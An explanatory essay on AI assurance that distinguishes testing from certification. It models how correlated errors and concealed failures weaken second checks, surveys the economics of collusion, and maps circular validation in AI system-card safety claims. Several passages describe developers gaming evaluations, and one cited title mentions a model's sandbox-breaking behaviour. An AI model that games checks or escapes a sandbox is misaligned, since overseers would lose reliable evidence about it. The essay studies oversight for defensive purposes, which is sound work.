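# Separating Measurement from Certification in AI Assurance

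## What measuring, certifying and accrediting mean

AI assurance is the work of giving people good grounds for relying on an AI system that they did not build. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) includes in it every technique and activity used to evaluate a system's expected properties, from first design to daily use. Much of this work is either measurement, which means running tests on the system and reporting the results, or certification, which means formally stating that the system meets a requirement and answering for that statement. Everyday talk of a "tested" or "audited" system blurs the two because a certificate usually rests on measurements. Accountants, product certifiers and aviation authorities have spent decades working out who may measure and who may certify, while AI developers and their regulators have barely begun.

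In a made-up case, a developer has built a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. A hospital wants to put it on its website, provided it gives dangerous advice in at most 1% of cases. The developer sends the chatbot 1,000 patient questions, pays doctors to read the replies, and counts six dangerous ones, or 0.6%. The hospital has nobody on staff who can check that figure, so it wants a certificate before going ahead.

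### Four terms

Measurement means running tests on a system and reporting the observations with their uncertainty. Six dangerous replies in 1,000 is a measurement. Because so few replies were dangerous, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.3% (a 95% confidence interval), and a careful report includes that range. Anyone who designs the questions, runs them or grades the replies is a measurer. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary published by the two main international standards bodies for this field, defines testing in much the same way, as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) stress that testing does not include attestation, a formal statement that the object meets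 its requirements. Someone has to make that statement, though they can base it on a test.

Criteria are the requirements and pass marks against which someone judges the results. "At most 1%" is an incomplete criterion. Someone has to write down what makes advice dangerous, which questions count as cases, and whether the 1% applies to the measured rate or to the top of the plausible range. The developer's result passes on the first reading and fails on the second. Criteria can also leave out something important. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element does not help buyers who want to know that the pot is electrically safe. A criterion for the chatbot that covered only questions in English would have the same defect in a hospital where many patients write in other languages.

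Certification is a formal statement, by a party that answers for it, that a system or organisation meets stated criteria. The certifier is whoever decides from the evidence whether the criteria are met and signs the statement. ISO/IEC reserves the word for statements by an independent body and calls a maker's statement about its own product a declaration. Writers on AI use the word more loosely. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) use "self-certification" for cases where the applicant is also the certifier, and note that this creates a conflict of interest. Either way, the statement covers a defined scope, and ISO/IEC cautions that it is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. The body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it, and may repeat its checks from time to time to keep it valid. Repeat checks are important for a chatbot whose developer may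 swap the underlying model every few months.

Accreditation is a formal finding by a higher body that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. If the hospital knows only that an accredited laboratory tested the chatbot, it has learned something about the laboratory but nothing yet about the chatbot. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises private laboratories that certify workplace equipment, holds them to ISO/IEC standards and its own policies, and audits them afterwards. Even in a mature system, accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the standard for accreditors, as Carnahan and Phelps explain, though many schemes add peer assessment, in which staff of similar bodies examine one another.

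### First, second and third parties

The standards classify the people who do this work as first, second or third parties, according to their relation to the system. The developer is the first party. A second party is anyone with a user's interest in the system, such as the hospital. ISO/IEC also counts regulators as second parties when they act on behalf of consumers. A third party is independent of the developer and has no user's interest in the system.

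Whether an assessment counts as first-party depends on who controls the assessor. An outside consultant who acts for the developer and under its control is doing first-party work, so hiring an external firm does not by itself produce a third-party check. Usage in AI is again looser than in the standards. Kim and colleagues define third-party assessment as work by people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A separate department of the same company might qualify under that definition, but not under ISO/IEC's. A reader who sees "third-party tested" in a developer's report therefore needs to know which definition the writer used.

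ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. The two usually occur together, but a laboratory that no developer controls may still favor a particular result, perhaps because it wants the next contract, and a developer's own employee may test impartially. Independence is easier for outsiders to check, which is probably one reason rules rely on it so heavily.

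Manufacturers, buyers and independent firms may all test, and Carnahan and Phelps count the laboratories of all three as testing laboratories. Certification is more restricted. A matrix of who may do what on the American National Standards Institute's Standards Portal marks certification as not applicable to manufacturers and buyers.

### Five functions in an assurance chain

The hospital wants a safe chatbot. Before it has a certificate it can rely on, people have to do five jobs, each of which settles a different question.

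| Function | Question to settle | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | What must the system do, and how well? | Dangerous advice in at most 1% of cases, with "dangerous" and "case" defined |
| Measuring | What happened in the test? | Six dangerous replies to 1,000 questions |
| Reviewing the evidence | Does this test bear on these criteria, and did the testers do it properly? | Whether the 1,000 questions resemble those that patients will send |
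| Deciding | Is that good enough, and who answers for saying so? | A signed certificate, or a refusal |
| Overseeing the decider | Why should anyone trust this certifier? | A higher body examines the certifier's competence and impartiality |

Review is the easiest job to overlook, because a published number looks final. ISO/IEC defines review as considering whether the testing and its results are suitable, adequate and effective for showing that the requirements are met. For the chatbot, a reviewer would check whether the doctors who graded the replies agreed with one another, and whether the developer tested the same version that the hospital will receive. The reviewer would also ask what the 1,000 questions were for. Researchers at the Stanford AIMS Lab distinguish between using a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a compass and as a certificate. A test can be good enough for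 the first use and far too weak for the second. A developer who runs the same questions on every new version only needs to know whether it has improved, but a certifier needs the score itself to be accurate, so a measured 0.6% has to be close to the true figure among real patients.

Unlike a review, a decision ends in a commitment. ISO/IEC defines it as a conclusion that fulfilment of the requirements "has or has not been demonstrated". A refusal can therefore mean that the chatbot is dangerous, or merely that nobody has shown it to be safe enough. The person who signs takes on the consequences of being wrong, which affects what they are willing to sign. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), records one commenter's view that if auditors of AI systems are to face liability for false assurance, as financial auditors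 do, their audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. A measurer faces no such pressure and can report a range.

The functions also fail in different ways. Cihon and colleagues distinguish certificates that misstate whether the object meets the criteria from accurate certificates whose criteria do not serve the scheme's purpose. Better testing, closer review and a more careful decision can prevent an inaccurate certificate, but they do not correct a badly chosen pass mark. For example, if 1% is too high for questions about children's doses, an accurate certificate does not make the system safe for that use.

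Most of the terms now used in AI cover more than one of these functions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation that runs it. It defines an "audit" as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives assurance that a company's claims are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Such an audit includes measuring and reviewing, and ends in something close to a decision. Kim and colleagues use "audit" more narrowly, for an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find problems. An announcement that a developer has "commissioned an external audit" could therefore describe several different arrangements, and it is useful to find out which of the five jobs the auditor agreed to do.

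### The principle, and two ideas that resemble it

The principle is that the party that measures should not certify its own results. If a laboratory writes the 1,000 questions, runs them and grades the replies, someone else should decide whether the evidence satisfies the 1% criterion and sign the certificate.

The definitions don't require the tester and the certifier to be separate. ISO/IEC's third party must be independent of the developer and the user, but one third party could do both the testing and the certifying. Cihon and colleagues say that the assessor and certifier may be one actor or two, and in their example a consulting firm assesses a company's AI system and a government agency certifies it. The party labels describe each checker's relationship to the developer, not the checkers' relationship to each other, so a scheme can have independent checkers without separating testing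 from certifying, or the reverse.

Separating measurement from certification is different from having outsiders do the testing, though people often confuse the two. Calls for outside testing have gained support in AI, but such testing does not produce a certificate. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, companies test their models in-house, outside evaluators add their own tests, and the developers then decide whether to release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model before release and narrowed its assessment to fit, but got only four. SecureBio's job was to measure the model, while OpenAI decided whether to release it.

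The hospital could end up in the same position if an independent laboratory tests the chatbot and reports 0.9%, and the developer then announces that its product is ready for patients. Outsiders have tested it, but only the seller has said that 0.9% is good enough. If the laboratory issued the certificate itself, it would be ruling on whether its own questions were suitable and its own grading sound. This is self-review, which means judging one's own work. Taken alone, the principle would let the developer run the tests, provided that a separate body reviewed them and signed. Whether a certifier should accept a developer's own tests is a further, harder question.

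Publishing results is different from certifying them. Suppose the developer posts all 1,000 questions and replies online. Anyone can then look for mistakes, and outsiders sometimes catch what professionals miss. But nobody is obliged to look, and nobody has signed off on the results. The hospital, which could not judge the 0.6% figure, can hardly judge 1,000 medical conversations. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that voluntary disclosures earn only limited trust because nobody has verified them. They also point out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a company that keeps quiet avoids this exposure. Certification does not require full publication either. *Frontier AI Auditing* envisages a complete report for the company's board and a redacted one for everyone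 else.

### Why the question is pressing

Developers still do most of the testing of their own models, and recent promises of outside checks do not settle how the work will be divided. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The companies have since agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports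 no date by which the auditors must finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. "Auditor or evaluator" could mean someone who measures, someone who judges, or one firm that does both. The companies write the standards themselves, and no one in the four layers is responsible for issuing a certificate or checking the auditor from outside.

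## Why a party's check of its own results adds little

Suppose the laboratory that tested the hospital's chatbot rechecks its own work before anyone signs. It will catch some slips, such as a miscounted reply or a spreadsheet formula error, and no competent laboratory skips this step. But the same people are doing the recheck, and gaps in their knowledge can lead them to make the same mistake twice, which is called shared error. They also have the same stake in the outcome, which gives them a reason to pass the chatbot. And they are using the same questions, which whoever chose them could have picked because the chatbot would answer them well. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for the others.

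### Shared error

If the doctors who graded the 1,000 replies do not know that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, weakens some blood thinners, they will pass bad advice about it however often they reread the replies. A second check therefore adds less the more often it misses the same errors as the first.

Suppose each check misses an unsafe system 10% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, both checks miss the same unsafe system 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the second check always misses whatever the first one missed, the figure stays at 10% and the second check was a waste of money. The cases in between depend on the correlation r between the two misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide:

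P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.1 + r × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.09r

At r = 0.5 both checks miss 5.5% of unsafe systems, more than half of what one check would miss alone.

The hospital cares about how many certificates are wrong. Suppose 20% of the systems that developers submit are unsafe, and safe ones always pass. Of 1,000 systems, the 800 safe ones get certificates, along with 2 of the 200 unsafe ones at r = 0, 11 at r = 0.5 and 20 at r = 1. The share of certified systems that are unsafe is then about 0.25% at r = 0, 1.4% at r = 0.5 and 2.4% at r = 1. The share at r = 1 is exactly the same as with a single check.

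Software engineers have measured this kind of overlap directly. In the 1980s, some hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on the output, which works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program from one specification, without discussing it with each other, and each version was run on a million random test cases. Of the 27 versions, 23 got more than 99.9% of the cases right. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases, but this happened on 1,255. Four programmers made the same false assumption about comparing angles, and more than one forgot that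 three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed occurred at both universities. Some parts of a problem are probably just harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes on the same parts.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Their 48 working programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points, while the specification asked about the smallest circle containing them. Majority voting in groups of three still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131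 for a group. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases and the worst group on 419. Voting mostly removed mistakes that one program made alone, and left those that several programs shared.

If AI models do part of the checking, r may be high even across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. The more accurate models' errors overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In the formula, 0.77 means that both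 checks miss 7.9% of unsafe systems, while the human range gives 1.9% to 3.7%. These estimates are only a rough guide, because forecasting errors are not pass-or-fail misses and GPT-4o is now an old model.

To lower r, the second checker needs different people, different tools and above all different questions. Deliberately looking where the first checker did not can even push r slightly below zero, which is better than independence. If each checker misses 10% of unsafe systems, r can go as low as about −0.11, and then no unsafe system gets past both.

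### Interest

So far both checkers have been honest. Now suppose the measurer wants the chatbot to pass and hides 30% of the failures it finds. It could do this without committing fraud, for example by rerunning a failed test with gentler wording or by deciding that a borderline reply was unhelpful rather than dangerous.

Out of 100 unsafe systems, this measurer finds 90 and misses 10. It hides 27 of the 90, so 37 get a clean report. A certifier who only reads the reports cannot tell which clean ones are false, and lets all 37 through. A certifier who runs an independent test that also misses 10% lets through 3.7. The measurer and certifier were nominally separate in both cases, but the separation helped only when the certifier had its own evidence.

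The table adds the cases where the measurer hides failures and the retest also shares some of the measurer's blind spots. It keeps the assumptions that 20% of systems are unsafe and that safe ones always pass.

| Arrangement | Unsafe systems that get through | Certified systems that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One honest check | 10% | 2.4% |
| Two honest checks, r = 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Two honest checks, r = 0 | 1% | 0.25% |
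| Measurer hides 30%, certifier reads the report | 37% | 8.5% |
| Measurer hides 30%, certifier retests, r = 0.5 | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| Measurer hides 30%, certifier retests, r = 0 | 3.7% | 0.9% |

Even a retest with exactly the same blind spots (r = 1) would reduce the 37% to 10%, because the retester would find the failures that the measurer found and hid. A certifier who suspects concealment can therefore gain a lot by rerunning the original test, but would have to design a new test to address blind spots.

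The 30% concealment rate is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real rate among AI developers. Reported results seem to favor the developer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which third-party evaluations often gave substantially lower scores than the developers had reported. Part of the gap may be innocent, since developers often use nonstandard prompts and may know better than outsiders how to get good answers from their own model. But a hospital's patients will not use those prompts, so the developer's scores may still overstate how well the model will work for them.

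A second checker adds little if it has the same interest as the first. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, chose and paid their own pollution auditors. A competitor would at least have no wish to see the system pass. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal for outside scrutiny described earlier, lists OpenAI and Anthropic's safety assessments of each other's systems as a recent positive development. Rivals also bring different staff and some different tools. But two companies that expect to assess each other again next year might both go easy on each other.

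### Control of the criteria

Even a careful, honest tester can also get a misleading result if the test questions don't match what patients ask. Suppose one in ten of the hospital's patients asks about medicine doses for children. The chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of those cases and in 0.6% of all others. Its overall rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.6% = 1.04%, so it fails the 1% criterion. If the 1,000 test questions include none about children's doses, the expected result is 0.6%, which would pass. Another laboratory that repeats the test with the same questions will also get about 0.6%.

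A developer that decides which tests count can pass a test its chatbot should fail, even without knowing the chatbot's weak spots. If the limit is ten dangerous replies to 1,000 questions, a chatbot whose true rate is 1.5% has about a 12% chance of passing. If the developer runs five fresh sets of 1,000 questions and submits only the best result, that chance rises to nearly half, although every number in the submission is correct.

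*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes two cases in which a developer had this sort of influence. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed the problems did not know this, and OpenAI's role became public only on the day it announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, after tuning it for conversational style. The version it released to the public was substantially different. Neither case proves that a score was false, since OpenAI may not have used the solutions and the votes for Meta's model were presumably real.

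According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the companies that build the most advanced models largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. An outside laboratory that accepts these terms can avoid some of the errors a developer would repeat when checking its own results, but it still tests only what the developer chose. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set out which systems need independent verification, and verifiers to apply those rules without deciding for themselves which risks deserve regulation.

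### What economic models add

Economists have modeled when a checker will strike a deal with the party it checks, and what an honest checker will choose to reveal. The models are simplified and don't measure how often checkers behave in these ways, but they show the conditions under which separation helps.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) is the standard starting point. An owner employs a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows how productive the job is, the owner does not, and the supervisor sometimes finds evidence of it. The supervisor can suppress this evidence but cannot forge it. The worker gains if it stays hidden and can pay the supervisor to hide it, and Tirole assumes that both will keep to such a deal. The owner then does best by making these deals unprofitable, which means paying the supervisor at least as much to report the evidence as the worker would pay to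 hide it. Supervision remains useful but costs more than it would with an honest supervisor. For the chatbot, if a hidden failure is worth $2 million to the developer, the checker has to stand to gain or lose about that much from reporting it. A laboratory that checks its own results with no such stake has little reason to report a failure.

The developer could also pay the laboratory not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility and a cost of supervising to Tirole's model. They find that the owner can ignore such payments if supervision is cheap and likely to find something. Much AI testing is expensive and often inconclusive, so it does not fit that condition well.

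*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) comes closest to the question of separating measurement from certification. In its model, several self-interested regulators divide the tasks and the monitoring of one firm, which has private information about itself. This division makes capture harder and improves welfare. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) explains that each regulator learns a different piece of information and cannot see what the other has learned. Neither then knows exactly how much its silence is worth to the firm, so it bargains badly and side deals fail more often. The result holds as long as the regulators make "safe side-contracting offers", roughly those the firm would accept whatever its private characteristics. It would not carry over to a laboratory and a certifier that share an office and discuss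 every file.

Hiriart and colleagues extend the argument to two monitors who look for the same fact at different times. One inspects a firm's safety precautions before any accident, and the other investigates after one. If a single body does both, the firm can spread its bribes over two occasions, which costs it less in the model because large bribes are disproportionately hard to transfer. If the bodies are separate, the later one may expose both the firm's carelessness and the earlier deal. Hiriart and colleagues give the example of Canada, where the Department of Transport set the safety rules, licensed the airlines and investigated the crashes until worries about its independence led the government to set up a separate safety board. They also cite an opposing result by Shleifer and Vishny, that when several corrupt officials control one firm and each sets a bribe without regard to the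 others, the total is too high. Hiriart and colleagues think this might be convincing where institutions are weak.

A certifier that no one can bribe may still tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, considers sellers who know the quality of their goods and buyers who do not. A single certifier can find out the true quality, and it commits in advance to a fee and a rule about what it will reveal. Buyers are risk-neutral, so they pay the average value of what they might be getting. In these conditions the certifier earns most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Quesada and Peyrache (2003), in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, point out that the buyers' attitude to risk also matters.

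A made-up example shows why. Buyers value goods at anywhere from $0 to $100, evenly spread, and sellers value them at nothing. The certifier gives every applicant the same certificate and charges just under $50. Buyers take a missing certificate as a sign of the worst quality, so they pay $50 for a certified good and nothing for an uncertified one. Every seller therefore buys the certificate, even though it gives buyers no information about quality. If the certifier revealed the exact quality for a flat fee, sellers of poor goods would not apply, and the certifier could earn at most $12.50 per seller on average.

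The result is sensitive to its assumptions. Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, although competitors might also win customers by being lenient, as credit rating agencies are suspected of doing. Quesada and Peyrache find that when buyers dislike risk, the certifier discloses the exact quality of everything above a threshold. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a certifier can earn its maximum profit while revealing everything if the fee can depend on which certificate the seller gets. For AI, these models give at most a reason to be wary of a market with a single dominant certifier that writes its own rules.

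Sellers who design their own tests do worse still. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who does not yet know the quality of its product. The seller picks a test privately and can hide a bad result by claiming that the test produced nothing usable. Buyers know that sellers do this, so they pay less for a product without a result. The seller still chooses a pass/fail test that is too easy, because it wants to disclose any result that would raise the price even slightly. A product that barely passes then gets the same result as an excellent one. A sole certifier would set a higher bar than sellers, but would test fewer products. Prices would reflect quality better if a regulator imposed a minimum standard.

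### What a second check costs

Real tests also fail some safe systems. Suppose each check passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. Two independent checks in a row pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the safe systems, so the share of safe systems denied a certificate rises from 5% to almost 10%. Of 1,000 systems, 200 of them unsafe, one honest check certifies 760 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones. An independent second check reduces these numbers to 722 and 2, stopping 18 unsafe systems but denying certificates to 38 safe ones. Leaving its price aside, the second check is worth having if an unsafe system with a certificate does more than about twice as much harm as a safe system without one (38 ÷ 18 ≈ 2.1).

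This condition seems easy to meet for a chatbot that advises patients, because a patient may not recover from a wrong dose, while a developer can return with more evidence after a wrong rejection. But the threshold depends heavily on the circumstances. If only 2% of submitted systems are unsafe, the second check rejects about 47 safe systems to stop 1.8 unsafe ones, so a wrong certificate has to do about 26 times as much harm as a wrong rejection for the check to be worthwhile. If 20% are again unsafe and the measurer hides 30% of all the failures it finds, including the mistaken ones, an independent retest stops about 67 unsafe systems and rejects 39 safe ones. The retest is then worthwhile even if a wrong rejection does somewhat more harm than a wrong certificate.

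Correlation between the two checks' errors reduces both the benefit and the harm of the second check. If the checks share half of their errors of both kinds (r = 0.5), the second one stops 9 unsafe systems and rejects 19 safe ones. That is the same ratio as with independent errors, but the second check still costs just as much.

The laboratory may also work less carefully because a certifier will look at its results, while the certifier may assume that the laboratory was thorough. Knight and Leveson found this attitude in software engineering, where some advocates of duplicate programs argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. If the two checks are independent, their miss rates would each have to rise from 10% to about 32% before the pair did no better than one careful check. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.5, a rise to 17% is enough.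 Two checkers who share methods and trust each other could easily do worse than one checker who knows that nobody else will look.

These costs are a reason to save full second checks for the systems where mistakes matter most. Kalkar and colleagues propose criteria such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much autonomy the system has and how vulnerable the affected people are. They note that the same model may need independent verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

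In other cases, checking a sample may be enough. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) would let organisations evaluate their own models but have an independent evaluator rerun 2% of the submissions. Since 98% of the false reports would go unexamined, the sample works mainly as a deterrent. With a 2% chance of discovery, hiding a failure stops being profitable once the penalty is about fifty times the gain. The framework improves these odds by covering every organisation at least once per cycle and concentrating the other reruns on results close to a veto. But the evaluator reruns the organisation's own test materials, so it will discover altered results but will not notice if the test had no questions about children's doses.

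## Mapping the chain of checks behind an AI safety claim

A second check of a safety claim is worthwhile only if it is independent of the first. Readers can't tell this from the names on a safety report, because several organisations may have worked on the same claim while relying on one company's questions, grading tools or unverified statements. An assessor can find out by recording who did each part of the work behind a single claim and marking every point where one party took another's word.

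### How to draw the map

The claim has to be specific enough to be shown false. "The chatbot is safe" is too vague to trace. "Version 4 of the chatbot gives dangerous advice in at most 1% of this hospital's cases" can be traced because it names a system, a number and a setting. The version matters because developers often test one variant and sell another. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A test of how often Fable refuses dangerous biology questions is therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos does.

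The next step is to list who did each of seven jobs: choosing the criteria, building the test, running it, grading it, reviewing the evidence, making the decision, and publishing. Measurement is split into three jobs because one company may write the questions, another run them, and a third grade the answers. Publishing is included because the publisher chooses what outsiders see.

The map should show, beside each party's name, who paid for its work, whose tools it used and what access it had. Tools include the question set, the software that runs it and any AI model that grades the answers. Access covers which version of the AI system the party saw, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and whether it could look at the developer's internal results.

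The next step is to draw an arrow from A to B wherever A relies on something B said that A did not check. A path that returns to its start is circular validation, in which the party that produced a result also vouches for it, directly or through others.

In the hospital's case, suppose the developer advertises a certificate. The certifier read a laboratory's report but ran no tests of its own. The laboratory ran the developer's 1,000 questions and graded the replies with software that the developer supplied. The chain of checks runs developer → certifier → laboratory → developer, so although three organisations have their names on the result, it still depends on the developer's own questions and grading software.

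It helps to label each arrow with what the party took on trust. If the laboratory's own doctors had graded the replies, the path would still lead back to the developer for the questions but no longer for the grades. The hospital would then know that it needs new questions but does not need to change the grading.

A claim can still be true if its chain of checks contains a loop. You can see how much the loop matters by removing every arrow that ends at the developer and looking at the evidence that remains. In the example, the laboratory has confirmed that the chatbot gave those replies to those questions, which has some value, but the hospital still relies on the developer's judgment of whether the replies were dangerous.

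Some boxes will stay blank because nobody will say who graded the answers or who paid. A cautious reader puts the developer's name in a blank box until someone shows otherwise, and does the same when a source is unnamed. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic passes on a security firm's report that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Anthropic does not name the firm, so a reader can trace the claim only as far as Anthropic.

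### A map of one claim about Claude Mythos 5.2

When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the model's tests and risks. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic claims that using the model internally does not double the pace of its AI research. Doubling would cross a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for what it must do as its models become more capable. This account follows *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by thezvi, a blogger who goes through each major system card and quotes it at length. The outside party is METR, a nonprofit that tests how much advanced models can do on their own.

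| Job | Who did it | Resources and access |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the criteria | Anthropic | Its own policy, which it also interprets |
| Building the test | Anthropic, for its internal research benchmarks | Its own staff and unpublished tasks |
| Running the test | Anthropic ran its benchmarks; METR tested the model separately | METR had an early version, under the name "Model 3 Early" |
| Grading | Anthropic scored its benchmarks; METR judged what it saw | Anthropic's scores stayed in its hands until it reported them |
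| Reviewing the evidence | METR, in part | METR's own tests, plus results that Anthropic reported to it |
| Deciding | Anthropic | All of the above |
| Publishing | Anthropic | A card with a section on METR's findings |

Anthropic's card contains METR's findings, so there is an arrow from Anthropic to METR. Those findings include two results that METR attributes to Anthropic, so there is also an arrow from METR back to Anthropic. In one, the model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each worth about a month of unpublished academic work. In the other, it nearly saturated a long task on which earlier models had managed half to three quarters. METR disclosed the source of these results with the words "Anthropic reports," and without them a reader could not see the loop.

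Once the returning arrow is removed, METR's own tests remain. The blogger's impression is that they were few and close to anecdotal. METR also ran them on an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the released one. That difference helps Anthropic's case, since a weaker model should speed up research less, but only a party with both versions can confirm the difference. METR's main conclusion also didn't address whether the model could double the pace of research. It was that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic, which is a much higher bar.

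Other evidence on the doubling question pointed the other way. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, with a plausible range of roughly 1.6 to 2.3. Given those figures, thezvi argues, Anthropic could not say with confidence that the factor was below 2. The estimate was for a newer internal model, so it does not directly contradict the card. Its relevance depends on how similar the two models are, and thezvi thinks they are reasonably close.

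The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, to say that it had met the threshold. The policy applies when the company "observes or expects" a given acceleration, and Anthropic now expected it from future models. The card and the filing are technically compatible, but Anthropic wrote the rule, judged its own results under it, and chose when to apply the word "expect". A separate certifier would have had to settle what the word meant before looking at the results.

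The same gap appears in the card's section on biology. Expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scenarios, and graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. The blogger agrees, but wants to know what score would have reached it. Without a pass mark fixed in advance, Anthropic is choosing the criteria and making the decision in a single step.

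A reader outside Anthropic has very little to go on except the company's word. None of this shows that Anthropic decided badly. thezvi thinks most such decisions turn out well, but objects to one of the three main ones in this card.

### Loops that recur in AI

The simplest loop has only one party. OpenAI begins its conclusions in the GPT-6.2 card with "we determined", as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" thresholds for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. These findings were unwelcome because each one brings extra work, so a party that judges itself does not always judge in its own favor. But OpenAI also designed the safeguards meant to make the release acceptable, and judged that they were enough.

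A developer also controls how much each test counts. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations "used to assess" a threshold from "additional informational assessments". This distinction is sensible and lets readers see which results mattered to the decision, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether a bad score counts as evidence about the threshold or only as background. Among the biology tests that Turner (2026) quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, two are OpenAI's own and one comes from an outside group, Sequitur Research. OpenAI labels all three exploratory. One of OpenAI's tests uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. On a map, the academics belong next to OpenAI in the box for building the test, because they supplied the results that OpenAI turned into a test and scored.

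When releases come quickly, a safety claim can rest on checks done for earlier models. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5.2 poses little risk from misaligned behavior by listing what has changed since its previous argument. By the blogger thezvi's count, five of the eight main claims carry over unchanged. Two others lost some support as the model became more capable, but Anthropic held that more than enough remained. This saves everyone from rereading the same pages, but thezvi fears that Anthropic will dismiss one more small change with each release until the original argument no longer holds. A map of the checks should trace each carried-over claim back to the release in which somebody last tested it from scratch.

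#### Benchmarks that a developer has funded or seen

The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, but OpenAI funded it, which adds a link to the map that readers did not expect. A high score for an OpenAI model rests partly on OpenAI's word that it did not train on the problems it could see. This makes the check circular for OpenAI's models but not for other developers' models, so circularity has to be assessed for each claim rather than for the benchmark as a whole.

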